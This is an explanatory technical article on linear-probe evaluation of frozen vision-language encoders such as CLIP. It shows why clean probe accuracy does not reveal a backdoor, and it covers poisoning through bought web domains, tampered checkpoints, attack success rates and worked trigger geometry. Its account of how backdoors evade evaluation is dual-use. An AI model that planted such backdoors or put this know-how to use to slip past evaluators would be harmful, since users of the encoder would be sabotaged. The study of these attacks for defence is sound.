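# Linear-probe evaluation of frozen vision-language encoders and its sensitivity to backdoors

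## Frozen encoders, linear probes and backdoors

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into an embedding, which is a vector of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these embeddings while the encoder stays frozen, meaning its weights don't change. If a classifier this simple can sort images correctly from their embeddings, the encoder must already have separated the different kinds of image, so the probe's accuracy is a standard measure of the encoder's quality.

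Vision-language encoders come in pairs, one for images and one for text. The best-known pair is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Many users download a trained encoder and fit a probe to it for their own task, so an attacker can sabotage their results by tampering with the encoder. The attacker can plant a backdoor, which is an alteration that leaves the encoder working normally on ordinary images but sends any image with a certain pattern (the trigger), such as a small patch in one corner, to a class the attacker chooses (the target class). On ordinary images, a probe on the altered encoder may score just as well as a probe on an unaltered one.

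### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The training used only the pairing of each image with its caption, without class labels.

Training proceeds in batches. From a batch of N image-caption pairs, the image encoder produces N image embeddings and the text encoder N text embeddings, all scaled to length one. The procedure then compares every image with every caption by taking the inner product of their embeddings. For vectors of length one this equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles. A batch of 1,024 pairs gives 1,024 matching comparisons and 1,047,552 non-matching ones. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders so that the similarities of matching pairs rise and those of non-matching pairs fall. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*,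 a study of how to remove backdoors, write the quantity to be minimised as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

Here I<sub>j</sub> is the embedding of the j-th image, T<sub>k</sub> is the embedding of the k-th caption, the angle brackets denote the inner product, and τ is the temperature, a positive number that also changes during training. Each fraction in the left-hand sum compares one image's similarity to its own caption with its similarities to all N captions in the batch, and lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand sum does the same for each caption and all the images. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the loss approaches zero as the fractions approach 1.

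Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of two other captions, and τ is 0.1. The three exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, so the fraction is 0.79. Halving τ to 0.05 would raise the fraction to 0.96, because a smaller τ magnifies the differences between similarities.

The formula does not depend on whether a caption is true. Training moves the embedding of a fox image captioned "a badger" towards the text about badgers, just as it would for an image of a real badger. Poisoning the training data exploits this.

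### Two ways to classify with the result

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes two typical uses of a contrastively trained model, as a zero-shot classifier and as a source of embeddings for a linear classifier trained later. For example, a wildlife survey might need to tell foxes from badgers. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses embeddings of only two numbers, and a new photograph has the embedding (0.8, 0.6).

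The zero-shot classifier needs no labelled photographs. The surveyor writes a sentence for each class, "A photo of a fox." and "A photo of a badger.", and runs both through the text encoder. If the sentences' embeddings are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the photograph has a similarity of 0.96 with the fox sentence and 0.60 with the badger sentence, so the classifier assigns it to "fox".

For the linear probe, the surveyor instead collects perhaps 200 labeled photographs, computes their embeddings with the frozen image encoder, and fits a set of weights for each class. The fit usually includes an added constant, which I omit from the sum below because it doesn't change the idea.

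If the fit gives weights of (3, −1) for "fox" and (−1, 2) for "badger", the photograph scores 1.8 for fox and 0.4 for badger, so the probe also assigns it to "fox".

The linear probe and the zero-shot classifier both multiply the image embedding by one vector per class and take the highest score, so the zero-shot classifier is itself a linear classifier. Its class vectors come from sentences, while the probe's come from labelled images. The two therefore rely on different readouts, the readout being the part of the model's output that a task uses. The probe uses only image embeddings, while the zero-shot classifier uses the similarity between image and text. Carlini and Terzis point out that training on poisoned data can accommodate a false caption by moving the image embedding, the text embedding or both. A fault confined to the text encoder could therefore ruin the zero-shot classifier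 and leave the probe unaffected.

### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

Poisoning is interference with a model during training, and a backdoor is one form of it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal.

Availability poisoning, also called "indiscriminate" or "untargeted" poisoning, makes a model worse in general, until it is of little use. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), the survey that inspired NIST's classification, gives the example of a linear classifier for street signs. The attacker adds training samples that rotate the boundary between classes, so the classifier labels stop signs as speed limit signs. According to NIST, a sharp drop in ordinary performance metrics usually reveals these attacks. A linear probe would therefore be a reasonable way to detect them.

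Targeted poisoning changes the result for one or a few chosen inputs. The attacker might want one photograph of a fox to be classified as a badger, with every other fox unaffected. In a test set of 1,000 images, this lowers accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and not at all if the photograph is not in the set.

A backdoor works on any image that carries the trigger. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the attacker therefore has to act during training and then add the trigger to the input when the model is in use. The trigger can also be a physical object. NIST cites a face recognition experiment in which sunglasses and earrings worked as triggers.

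An attacker can backdoor an ordinary classifier by attaching the wrong label to training images, but an encoder has no class labels yet. The attacker can only influence where triggered images land in the embedding space and hope that a classifier trained later assigns that region to the target class. Bansal and colleagues measured this displacement on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The average cosine similarity between an image and its triggered copy was about 0.8 in a clean CLIP model (converted from the distance they report) and about 0.19 in a poisoned one, where the triggered images clustered together regardless of what they showed.

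### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 photographs, 100 from each of ten animal classes, with "badger" as the target class. A probe assigns 820 of the unaltered photographs to their correct class, so its clean accuracy is 82%.

To find the attack success rate, a tester sets aside the photographs of badgers, which the probe should label "badger" anyway. The tester then adds the trigger to the remaining photographs, runs them through the same encoder and probe, and counts how many the probe labels "badger". If it labels 855 of 900 that way, the attack success rate is 95%.

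Studies differ on whether the attack success rate should exclude test images that already belong to the target class. Bansal and colleagues exclude them, whereas *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) includes all triggered test images. The choice makes little difference for a strong backdoor, but it matters when the rate is near zero. Suppose the target class is "badger", and a probe on a clean encoder assigns that label to 82 of 100 badger images and 18 of 900 images of other animals. The attack success rate is 2% if the badger images are excluded and 10% if they are included, even though the encoder has no backdoor.

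An attack success rate means little without the same figure from a clean reference encoder, one with the same architecture and training but no backdoor. Jia and colleagues report an attack success rate of 10.38% for a clean encoder on STL10, a dataset with ten classes. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, their clean encoder reached 37.53%, which they attribute to the target digit being the most common one.

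The two measures use different inputs. Clean accuracy depends only on what happens to the 1,000 unaltered photographs, and attack success rate only on what happens to the triggered copies. Fixing the answers for one set leaves the answers for the other open, so in principle any pair of values can occur:

| Invented case | Correct, of 1,000 clean images | Assigned to "badger", of 900 triggered images of other animals | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
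|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good encoder, no backdoor | 820 | 18 | 82% | 2% |
| Good encoder, strong backdoor | 820 | 855 | 82% | 95% |
| Poor encoder, no backdoor | 400 | 45 | 40% | 5% |
| Poor encoder, strong backdoor | 400 | 855 | 40% | 95% |

Real encoders show the same independence. Jia and colleagues made three poisoned encoders that differed in the photograph of a truck the attack used as its reference for the target class. Clean accuracy on STL10 was 76.18%, 76.10% and 75.63%, against 76.14% for the clean encoder. The attack success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. (Their classifier was a small neural network with two hidden layers, not a linear probe, but the arithmetic of the two measures is the same.)

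A low attack success rate does not mean that the probe classifies triggered images correctly. If the probe labels a triggered fox as a hare, and hare is not the attacker's target class, the attack has failed but the surveyor still gets the wrong species.

### Who can plant a backdoor

Large image-caption datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain on the list can therefore choose which images later users receive from it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million pairs. Carlini and Terzis had already planted backdoors by poisoning the same share of a much smaller dataset.

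Someone who buys a domain has less control than Carlini and Terzis assumed, because the buyer controls the images but not the captions. Carlini and colleagues simulated this weaker attack by replacing 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M. The attack, which was targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, changed the zero-shot result for a chosen image 60% of the time.

The other possible attacker distributes the encoder itself. Anyone can download a checkpoint, which is a file of trained weights, alter it and republish it. Jia and colleagues consider both a dishonest original provider and a third party who republishes a tampered copy, for example on GitHub. This attacker has far more control than a contributor of web data, who can insert some examples but can't control the training. A republisher can also measure the altered encoder's clean accuracy before releasing it, and try again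 if it has dropped.

It is unclear how often these attacks happen. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs of malicious domain purchases and found none. The real incidents that NIST lists concern a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-detection service, all of which, unlike a frozen encoder, kept learning from new inputs after release. These sources report no known incident involving a backdoored encoder, so the case for taking such backdoors seriously rests on experiments and the ease of access.

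A user who trains a probe would have difficulty noticing a backdoor in the encoder. The training data for a downloaded checkpoint may be unavailable, and hundreds of millions of pairs are too many to check by hand. If someone tampered with the encoder after training, inspecting the original data would not reveal it. The user's own labelled images, which train the probe, contain no trigger. Carlini and Terzis, as well as Jia and colleagues, assume that the attacker cannot access these images or influence how the user trains the classifier.

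Users can compute clean accuracy in an afternoon, but they cannot compute the attack success rate because they don't know the trigger. Researchers can report both because they planted the backdoor themselves.

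## What a linear probe measures in a frozen contrastive encoder

Linear probes began as a way to study a network's intermediate layers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer of an image network, without changing the network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the deepest layer in the paper's table.

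Each layer computes its output from the layer before it, so it can keep or lose information about the image but can't add any. That fall occurs because later layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference form makes by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same picture. The dump contains everything in the photograph, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from it. Probes, in their words, "only measure the level of linear separability".

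Researchers later began using probes to compare whole encoders. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces this shift through several studies, including OpenAI's evaluation of CLIP.

### The CLIP protocol

Write f(x) for the vector that the frozen encoder gives for an image x at the layer the probe reads. With a weight vector w<sub>k</sub> for each class k, and the added constant b<sub>k</sub> that the fox-and-badger example left out, the probe's rule is

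$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_k\,\big(w_k\cdot f(x)+b_k\big)$$

OpenAI fitted these weights by logistic regression, which turns the scores into probabilities and rewards a high probability for the correct class. Up to constant factors, for n labelled images with correct classes y<sub>i</sub>, it minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(w_{y_i}\cdot f(x_i)+b_{y_i})}{\sum_k\exp(w_k\cdot f(x_i)+b_k)}+\lambda\sum_k\lVert w_k\rVert^2$$

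In the earlier fox-and-badger example, the photograph scored 1.8 for fox and 0.4 for badger. These scores give fox a probability of 0.80, so the photograph adds 0.22 to the first sum. The second sum is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The weights in the example were (3, −1) and (−1, 2), and their squares add up to 15, so the penalty is 15λ.

As Alain and Bengio point out, fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum. OpenAI used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, with at most 1,000 iterations.

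To choose λ, OpenAI searched a grid of 96 values between 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>6</sup>, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The search started with seven widely spaced values and repeatedly halved the interval around the best one, which took about 15 fits instead of 96. OpenAI compared the values on a validation set separate from the test images. If a dataset had no usable validation set, OpenAI split one off from the training images. It then refit the probe on the training and validation images combined and reported its score on the test images.

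OpenAI ran the linear-probe evaluation on 27 datasets. Twelve came from an earlier evaluation suite, and OpenAI added fifteen, including traffic signs, satellite photographs, tumour slides and handwritten digits. It built two of the fifteen itself. The task in one is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in. The other consists of film reviews rendered as images, to test whether an encoder can read. The number of classes ranges from 2 to 1,000, and the number of training images from 1,000 to about 1.28 million. Most scores are plain accuracies, but a few datasets use other measures, such as accuracy averaged over classes, so the average over all 27 is not strictly an accuracy.

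### Which vector the probe reads

In CLIP's image encoder, the main network produces a feature vector, and a matrix called the projection maps that vector into the space that images share with text. The zero-shot classifier uses the projected vector, rescaled to length one. According to the appendix of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the probe on CLIP's vision transformers (networks that process an image as a grid of patches) uses the features from before the projection. For the versions built on ResNets, the appendix gives only the general rule that the probe uses the penultimate layer.

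The fox-and-badger example simplified matters by giving both classifiers the same vector. Suppose instead that the features of the photograph are (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) and that the projection keeps only the first two numbers, so the zero-shot classifier never receives the third. If two species differ only in that third number, a probe trained on all three features can separate them, but the zero-shot classifier can't, whatever sentences it uses.

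This gap also matters for tampering, because an attacker who altered only the projection could ruin the zero-shot classifier without changing the accuracy of a probe on the earlier features. Conversely, a disturbance confined to the third number would change the probe's input but not the zero-shot classifier's. A finding at one of these layers therefore may not hold at the other, and two probe scores are comparable only if both probes use features from the same layer.

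### Two sources of weights

The zero-shot classifier remains a linear classifier even when written in terms of the earlier features. Let P be the projection and t<sub>k</sub> the text embedding for class k. The similarity between image and text is t<sub>k</sub> · P f(x), divided by the length of P f(x). That length is the same for every class, so dividing by it can't change which class wins:

$$\arg\max_k\frac{t_k\cdot Pf(x)}{\lVert Pf(x)\rVert}=\arg\max_k\,(P^{\top}t_k)\cdot f(x)$$

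This is the probe's formula with w<sub>k</sub> = P<sup>⊤</sup>t<sub>k</sub> and b<sub>k</sub> = 0. Averaging the text embeddings of several sentences per class doesn't change the form, because the average is still one vector per class. For ImageNet, OpenAI averaged the embeddings of 80 phrasings.

The zero-shot classifier is one of the linear classifiers a probe could learn, so a probe trained with plenty of labels should do at least about as well. It did in OpenAI's tests, where zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below the probe's on most datasets and within 3 points of it on only five. Across datasets, the two scores had a correlation of 0.82.

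The probe's advantage over the zero-shot classifier disappears when there are few labels. Averaged over 20 datasets, the zero-shot classifier matched a probe trained on four images per class. OpenAI attributes this to the text naming the concept directly, whereas a few photographs can have several things in common. Four photographs of foxes might all show snow, for example, which leaves it unclear whether the label refers to the fox or the snow. OpenAI also tried penalizing the probe for moving away from the text-generated weights instead of away from zero. The best penalty found was often so heavy that the result was just the zero-shot classifier.

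### What a high score establishes

High probe accuracy shows that the labeled classes are close to linearly separable in the encoder's features, for images like those in the test set. The probe draws a flat boundary between each pair of classes, and its accuracy is the share of test images that fall on the correct side of every boundary between their own class and another.

A probe's accuracy on one test set may not carry over to images from other sources. When OpenAI fitted a probe to CLIP's features on the ImageNet training set, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points over the zero-shot classifier, to 85.4%. But average accuracy fell slightly on seven other datasets that contain many of the same classes but come from different sources. It dropped by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, and by 2.8 on a set of sketches. The only clear gain was on ImageNetV2, whose makers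 had closely followed the original ImageNet procedure. Much of what the probe learned from the 1.28 million training labels was evidently specific to ImageNet.

A high score also doesn't prove that training produced the separation. When Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, so we can learn little about an encoder from a score of 98% on them.

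### Why one encoder gets many scores

The number of labelled training images can greatly change a linear probe's score. OpenAI found that CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which scored 76.2% on ImageNet, performed about as well as a probe trained on 16 images per class. With the same encoder and test images, a probe trained on the full training set scored 85.4%.

More labels can also change which encoder comes out ahead. With 16 images per class, the best features among the publicly available models in OpenAI's comparison came from a BiT-M network, trained on a large version of ImageNet. With full training sets, a different network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, beat it by almost 5 points on average. (The first average covers 20 datasets and the second 27, which may account for part of the reversal.)

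Regularisation matters most when labels are scarce relative to the length of the feature vector. STL10 provides 1,000 training images, and the features of CLIP's ViT-L/14, one of its larger vision transformers, have 1,024 numbers. Unless the points are arranged in some special way, flat boundaries can fit any labelling of 1,000 points in 1,024 dimensions without error, even a random one. Training accuracy is then uninformative, and the penalty determines which of the many perfect fits the probe learns. If λ is too small, the probe also fits chance patterns in the training images. If λ is too large, the weights shrink towards zero and only the constants b<sub>k</sub> remain, so the probe assigns nearly everything to the most common class.

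The effect of a given L2 penalty strength λ depends on the scale of the encoder's features. If one encoder's features are ten times larger than another's, weights a tenth of the size produce the same class scores and incur a hundredth of the penalty. Two encoders with equally separable classes can therefore get different probe accuracies at the same λ. Many researchers rescale the features first, for instance by giving each feature a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes the internal states of vision-language models, calls this step essential, because without it the probe's accuracy reflected the size of the activations more than the information in them.

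A probe's accuracy also depends on the label set. A probe on ViT-L/14 scored 99.7% on STL10, 57.8% at counting objects in synthetic scenes and 42.9% at naming the country. These scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing would get about 0.5% right with 211 countries and about 12.5% with eight possible counts. The choice of datasets can change how encoders rank. On average, the self-supervised SimCLRv2 models did worse than BiT-M across the twelve older datasets but better across all 27. OpenAI suspected that the older suite favoured tasks resembling ImageNet, where a model trained on ImageNet labels has an advantage.

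Small differences between scores may also be noise. The dataset on distances to the nearest car has only 711 test images, so at an accuracy of 65% the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points.

### How researchers run probes now

Later studies keep the frozen encoder and the linear classifier but change most of the other settings. *CyCLIP* (2022), which proposes a variant of CLIP's training, trains its probes by gradient descent in small batches for a fixed 32 passes through the data and averages the scores over five random seeds. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025), on models that control robots, uses one fixed configuration on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which trains image and text encoders without non-matching pairs, omits the constants b<sub>k</sub> from its probe and standardises the features first. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026)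 trains its main probe on 50 images per ImageNet class and another on the full training set.

The table shows two of the settings. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each training step and acts much like the penalty λ.

| Study | Vector the probe reads | Control on large weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* | Features before the projection (vision transformers) | λ from a grid of 96 values, chosen for each dataset |
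| *CyCLIP* | Image embedding | Weight decay of 0.01 |
| *Don't Blind Your VLA* | Average of the patch vectors | None |
| *LeVLJEPA* | Summary token, before the projection head | Weight decay of 0.0001 |
| *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* | Average of the final patch vectors | λ from three values, chosen on a tenth of the training images |

A score from one row can't serve as the baseline for a score from another, although none of these choices is wrong. *CyCLIP* makes a consistent comparison by fitting its own probes to both CLIP and the new model.

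Some recent work probes single patches rather than whole images. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) fits a linear probe that labels each patch of a street scene or photograph, using encoders such as CLIP inside larger models that also generate text. It probes the encoder's output, the adapter that connects the encoder to the language model, and the language model's own layers. It keeps the version of each probe that did best on the validation images and reports results on those same images, which would tend to inflate the scores slightly. OpenAI avoids this by using a separate test set.

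### Probing and fine-tuning

The usual alternative to a probe is fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder along with the new classifier and generally gives higher accuracy on the task. OpenAI still chose probes, partly because fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can hide failures of the original training. Fine-tuning also has many more settings to choose, which would have made it much harder to compare 66 models on 27 datasets.

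*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten pairs of datasets. In each pair, classifiers were trained on one kind of image, such as photographs, and tested on both that kind and another, such as sketches. Fine-tuning was more accurate on the kind used in training (85% on average, against 83% for probing) but less accurate on the other kind (59%, against 66%).

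A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An encoder adds two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, and a classifier head multiplies the sum by a single number, initially 1. The correct output is 2x<sub>1</sub> + 2x<sub>2</sub>, but x<sub>2</sub> is zero in every training example. Probing changes only the head, from 1 to 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning in very small steps changes both the head and the encoder's weight on x<sub>1</sub> until each reaches about 1.41. Their product is 2, so the model is correct on the training examples. The encoder's weight on x<sub>2</sub> stays at 1 because x<sub>2</sub> is always zero in training, so the model multiplies x<sub>2</sub> by about 1.41 instead of 2.

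Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks and found the predicted pattern in real networks. Fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar images. Fine-tuning's disadvantage depends on good initial features and a large shift between datasets. With features from an older, weaker encoder, or a second dataset very similar to the first, fine-tuning could outperform probing on both datasets. On average, fitting a probe first and then fine-tuning from its weights did better than either method alone.

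A probe score describes a downloaded encoder as it arrived. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, which is why some defenders fine-tune in the hope of removing a backdoor.

### Control tasks and the limits of inference

A probe has trainable weights of its own, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned rather than what the encoder had already separated. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this and applied it to the language model ELMo. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random label, used wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random labels, so a probe can only memorise them. They call the gap between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks its selectivity.

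A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but had a much greater capacity to memorise, which is a good argument for keeping probes linear. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank representations differently. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4. For parts of speech, training the probe on fewer examples also raised selectivity.

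*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. It applied the same test to a probe that works by prompting a language model. That probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other experiments in the study had suggested that it learned little by itself. If a representation makes each word easy to identify, it already supplies most of the information needed to predict the random labels.

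Researchers still use control tasks, designing the labels around whatever shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the shortcut was a state's position in a language model's chain of reasoning, so one of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In the wildlife survey, if one camera took most of the badger photographs, a probe could score well by recognising that camera's background. Shuffling the species labels within each camera's photographs and refitting the probe would show how much of the score the camera alone can explain.

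In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing in language research, Belinkov (2021) says that whether a score of 87.8 is high or low depends on what it is compared with. He recommends lower and upper bounds, such as the scores of a probe on a randomised model and a dedicated model trained for the task. He thinks absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support and relative claims are more defensible. For backdoors, this favours comparing a suspect encoder with a clean reference encoder over judging its score alone.

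He also objects that a probe can find information that the original model never uses. This matters a great deal to someone trying to explain how a model works, but less to the wildlife surveyor, who will classify photographs with the probe itself and only needs the information to be there.

A linear probe requires someone to choose the property in advance and supply labels for it, and this is the limitation that bears most directly on backdoors. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), linear probes on the features of frozen vision encoders distinguished altered images from unaltered ones with accuracies of 0.86 to 0.91 on a control set. A non-linear classifier added at most 0.02, so a linear boundary was nearly enough. Those probes were trained on labelled examples of altered images, whereas a surveyor's probe is trained on images labelled only by species.

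## Why clean probe accuracy does not register a trigger

To test a downloaded encoder, an evaluator fits the probe on one set of ordinary photographs and measures its accuracy on another. Neither set contains the trigger, so the encoder's treatment of triggered images can't affect the score. It is harder to predict when a trigger that changes an image's features will also change the probe's prediction, because some triggers change the zero-shot classifier's prediction but not the probe's.

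### What the average leaves out

Clean accuracy is an average over untriggered test images. Suppose two encoders, f and g, produce identical features for every image without the trigger. The probe's weights depend only on the features of the untriggered training images, their labels and λ, so they are the same for both encoders. The test features are also the same, so the two clean accuracies are equal, even if the probe labels every triggered image "badger" with g but not with f.

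Such a pair exists for any clean encoder f. Let s(x) be 1 if the image x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, let v be any fixed vector, and define g(x) = f(x) + s(x)v.

Real poisoned encoders also differ a little from clean ones on ordinary images. If an image's features move by at most ε while the probe's weights stay fixed, the difference between its scores for classes k and l changes by at most ε‖w<sub>k</sub> − w<sub>l</sub>‖. Only images near a boundary can change predicted class, and some of those change from a wrong answer to the right one. Refitting the probe moves the boundaries slightly, which also changes predictions only for images close to them.

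If the trigger is a common object, such as a pair of sunglasses, a few ordinary test photographs will contain it. But if 5 out of 10,000 do, they can change the accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, which is well below the sampling error.

Training the probe gives no protection either, because the loss has one term for each labelled training image and none of those images carries the trigger. Two sets of weights that give the same scores on the training images have the same loss, even if one classifies triggered foxes correctly and the other labels them all "badger". Only the penalty λ can favour one over the other, and it depends on the size of the weights. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, point out that accuracy can fail to reveal a backdoor even when the classifier's own training set contains triggered examples. The classifier has low error on that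 set because it has learned the attacker's labels, and it also has low error on new clean data.

### When a trigger changes the answer

Let y be the true class of an image x, let t be the target class, and let d(x) be the shift that the trigger causes in the image's features. Without the trigger, the true class leads the target class by the clean margin

$$m(x)=(w_y-w_t)\cdot f(x)+b_y-b_t$$

With the trigger, the features are f(x) + d(x). The probe's score for the target minus its score for the true class is then (w<sub>t</sub> − w<sub>y</sub>) · d(x) − m(x), so the probe prefers the target when

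$$(w_t-w_y)\cdot d(x)>m(x)$$

In the earlier fox-and-badger example, the photograph had the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and scored 1.8 for fox and 0.4 for badger, a margin of 1.4. The badger weights minus the fox weights are (−4, 3). A trigger that shifts the embedding by (−0.3, 0.3) raises the badger score relative to the fox score by 2.1, which exceeds the margin, so the probe classifies the photograph as a badger. A shift of (0.3, 0.4) is longer but changes the relative score by −1.2 + 1.2 = 0, so the margin and the fox classification stay the same. The shortest shift that reaches the boundary has length 0.28, the margin divided by the length of (−4, 3).

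With more than two classes, a trigger succeeds only if the target class scores higher than every other class. A trigger meant to turn a fox into a "badger" can raise the "badger" score above the "fox" score and still fail because "hare" scores higher than both.

The left side of the inequality depends on the encoder's response to the trigger, and the right side depends on how clearly the probe recognises the clean image. If the trigger shifts all images by about the same amount, it redirects the borderline images first. An attack success rate of 50% could therefore mean that the trigger moves every image a moderate distance or that it moves half of them a long way.

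### When triggered images land together

Now suppose the encoder maps every triggered image to a single point c, whatever the image shows. The shift is then d(x) = c − f(x), and substituting it into the inequality cancels f(x):

$$w_t\cdot c+b_t>w_y\cdot c+b_y$$

The probe gives all triggered images the same label regardless of the original photograph, so the attack success rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on which class's region contains c.

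One of the three poisoned encoders from Jia and colleagues described earlier fits this pattern. Its attack success rate of 0.23% was measured on images that included trucks, the target class. A trigger with no effect would have given about 10%, because trucks were one of ten classes and the classifier would still have recognised most of them. At 0.23%, almost no trucks carrying the trigger were classified as trucks, as one would expect if the triggered images had landed together in another class's region. Another encoder's rate of 11.64% is harder to interpret, since a trigger with very little effect would give a similar figure.

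In practice, triggered images do not all collapse to a single embedding. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 0.01% of CLIP's training pairs and found an average cosine similarity of 0.78 between triggered images, compared with about 0.1 between natural ones. If embeddings have length one, triggered images typically lie 0.47 from their centre and natural images 0.95 from theirs, so the triggered cloud is about half as wide. A cloud of that size can lie across a probe's decision boundary, in which case the attack succeeds on only some triggered images.

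Similarity among triggered images also doesn't show which class they are near. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) argues that a successful attack must both bring triggered images close to the target class and keep them close to one another, even though contrastive training tends to spread embeddings apart. Its evidence comes from an encoder trained only on images.

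### A worked example with two classifiers

In this invented example, the probe and the zero-shot classifier read the same three-coordinate features. Every clean dog image has the features (1, 0, 0), and every clean banana image has (0, 1, 0). The text encoder supplies the zero-shot weights, which are (0.8, 0, −0.6) for "dog" and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for "banana". The attacker's target class is "banana".

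The probe has no bias terms and is fitted with the L2 penalty. The training features lie in the plane of the first two coordinates. Any part of a weight vector perpendicular to this plane would increase the penalty without changing the score of any training image, so the best fit has none. Since the two classes are mirror images, the banana weights minus the dog weights point along (−1, 1, 0). The value of λ affects only the length of this difference, so I use (−1, 1, 0) itself.

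The table follows one dog photograph through three possible triggers. A positive number means that the classifier answers "banana".

| Shift caused by the trigger | Resulting features | Zero-shot: banana minus dog | Probe: banana minus dog |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | −0.80 | −1.0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | +0.40 | −1.0 |
| (−0.7, 0.7, 0) | (0.3, 0.7, 0) | +0.32 | +0.4 |
| (−0.7, 0.7, −0.5) | (0.3, 0.7, −0.5) | −0.28 | +0.4 |

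Both classifiers label all clean dogs and bananas correctly, so clean accuracy is 100% in all four cases. The shift (0, 0, 1) redirects only the zero-shot classifier, because the probe gives the third coordinate no weight. The shift (−0.7, 0.7, 0) runs along the line from dogs to bananas and redirects both. In the last row, the third coordinate moves away from the banana text, so the zero-shot classifier still answers "dog" while the probe changes to "banana".

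In an attack through captions, training pulls triggered images towards the target's text. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes the result as a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's chosen concept, while clean images embed normally. In the example, this would move a triggered dog image along the straight line from (1, 0, 0) to the banana text at (0, 0.8, 0.6). The zero-shot answer changes after 37% of the distance and the probe's after 56%. A backdoor that moves images halfway would change the zero-shot answer but not the probe's, and one that moves them past 56% would change both. This would explain Carlini and Terzis's observation, which they left unexplained, that a backdoor sometimes worked on the zero-shot classifier but not on the probe.

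### The gap between images and text

The example depends on text weights that use a direction in which clean images don't vary. There is some reason to expect this in CLIP, because its image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this the modality gap and measured it on 5,000 captioned photographs as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

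$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> are the image and text embeddings of the i-th pair, scaled to length one. In CLIP the gap was 0.82 long. Each encoder's outputs also formed a narrow cone, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between two different images in the vision transformer and 0.51 between two captions in the text encoder.

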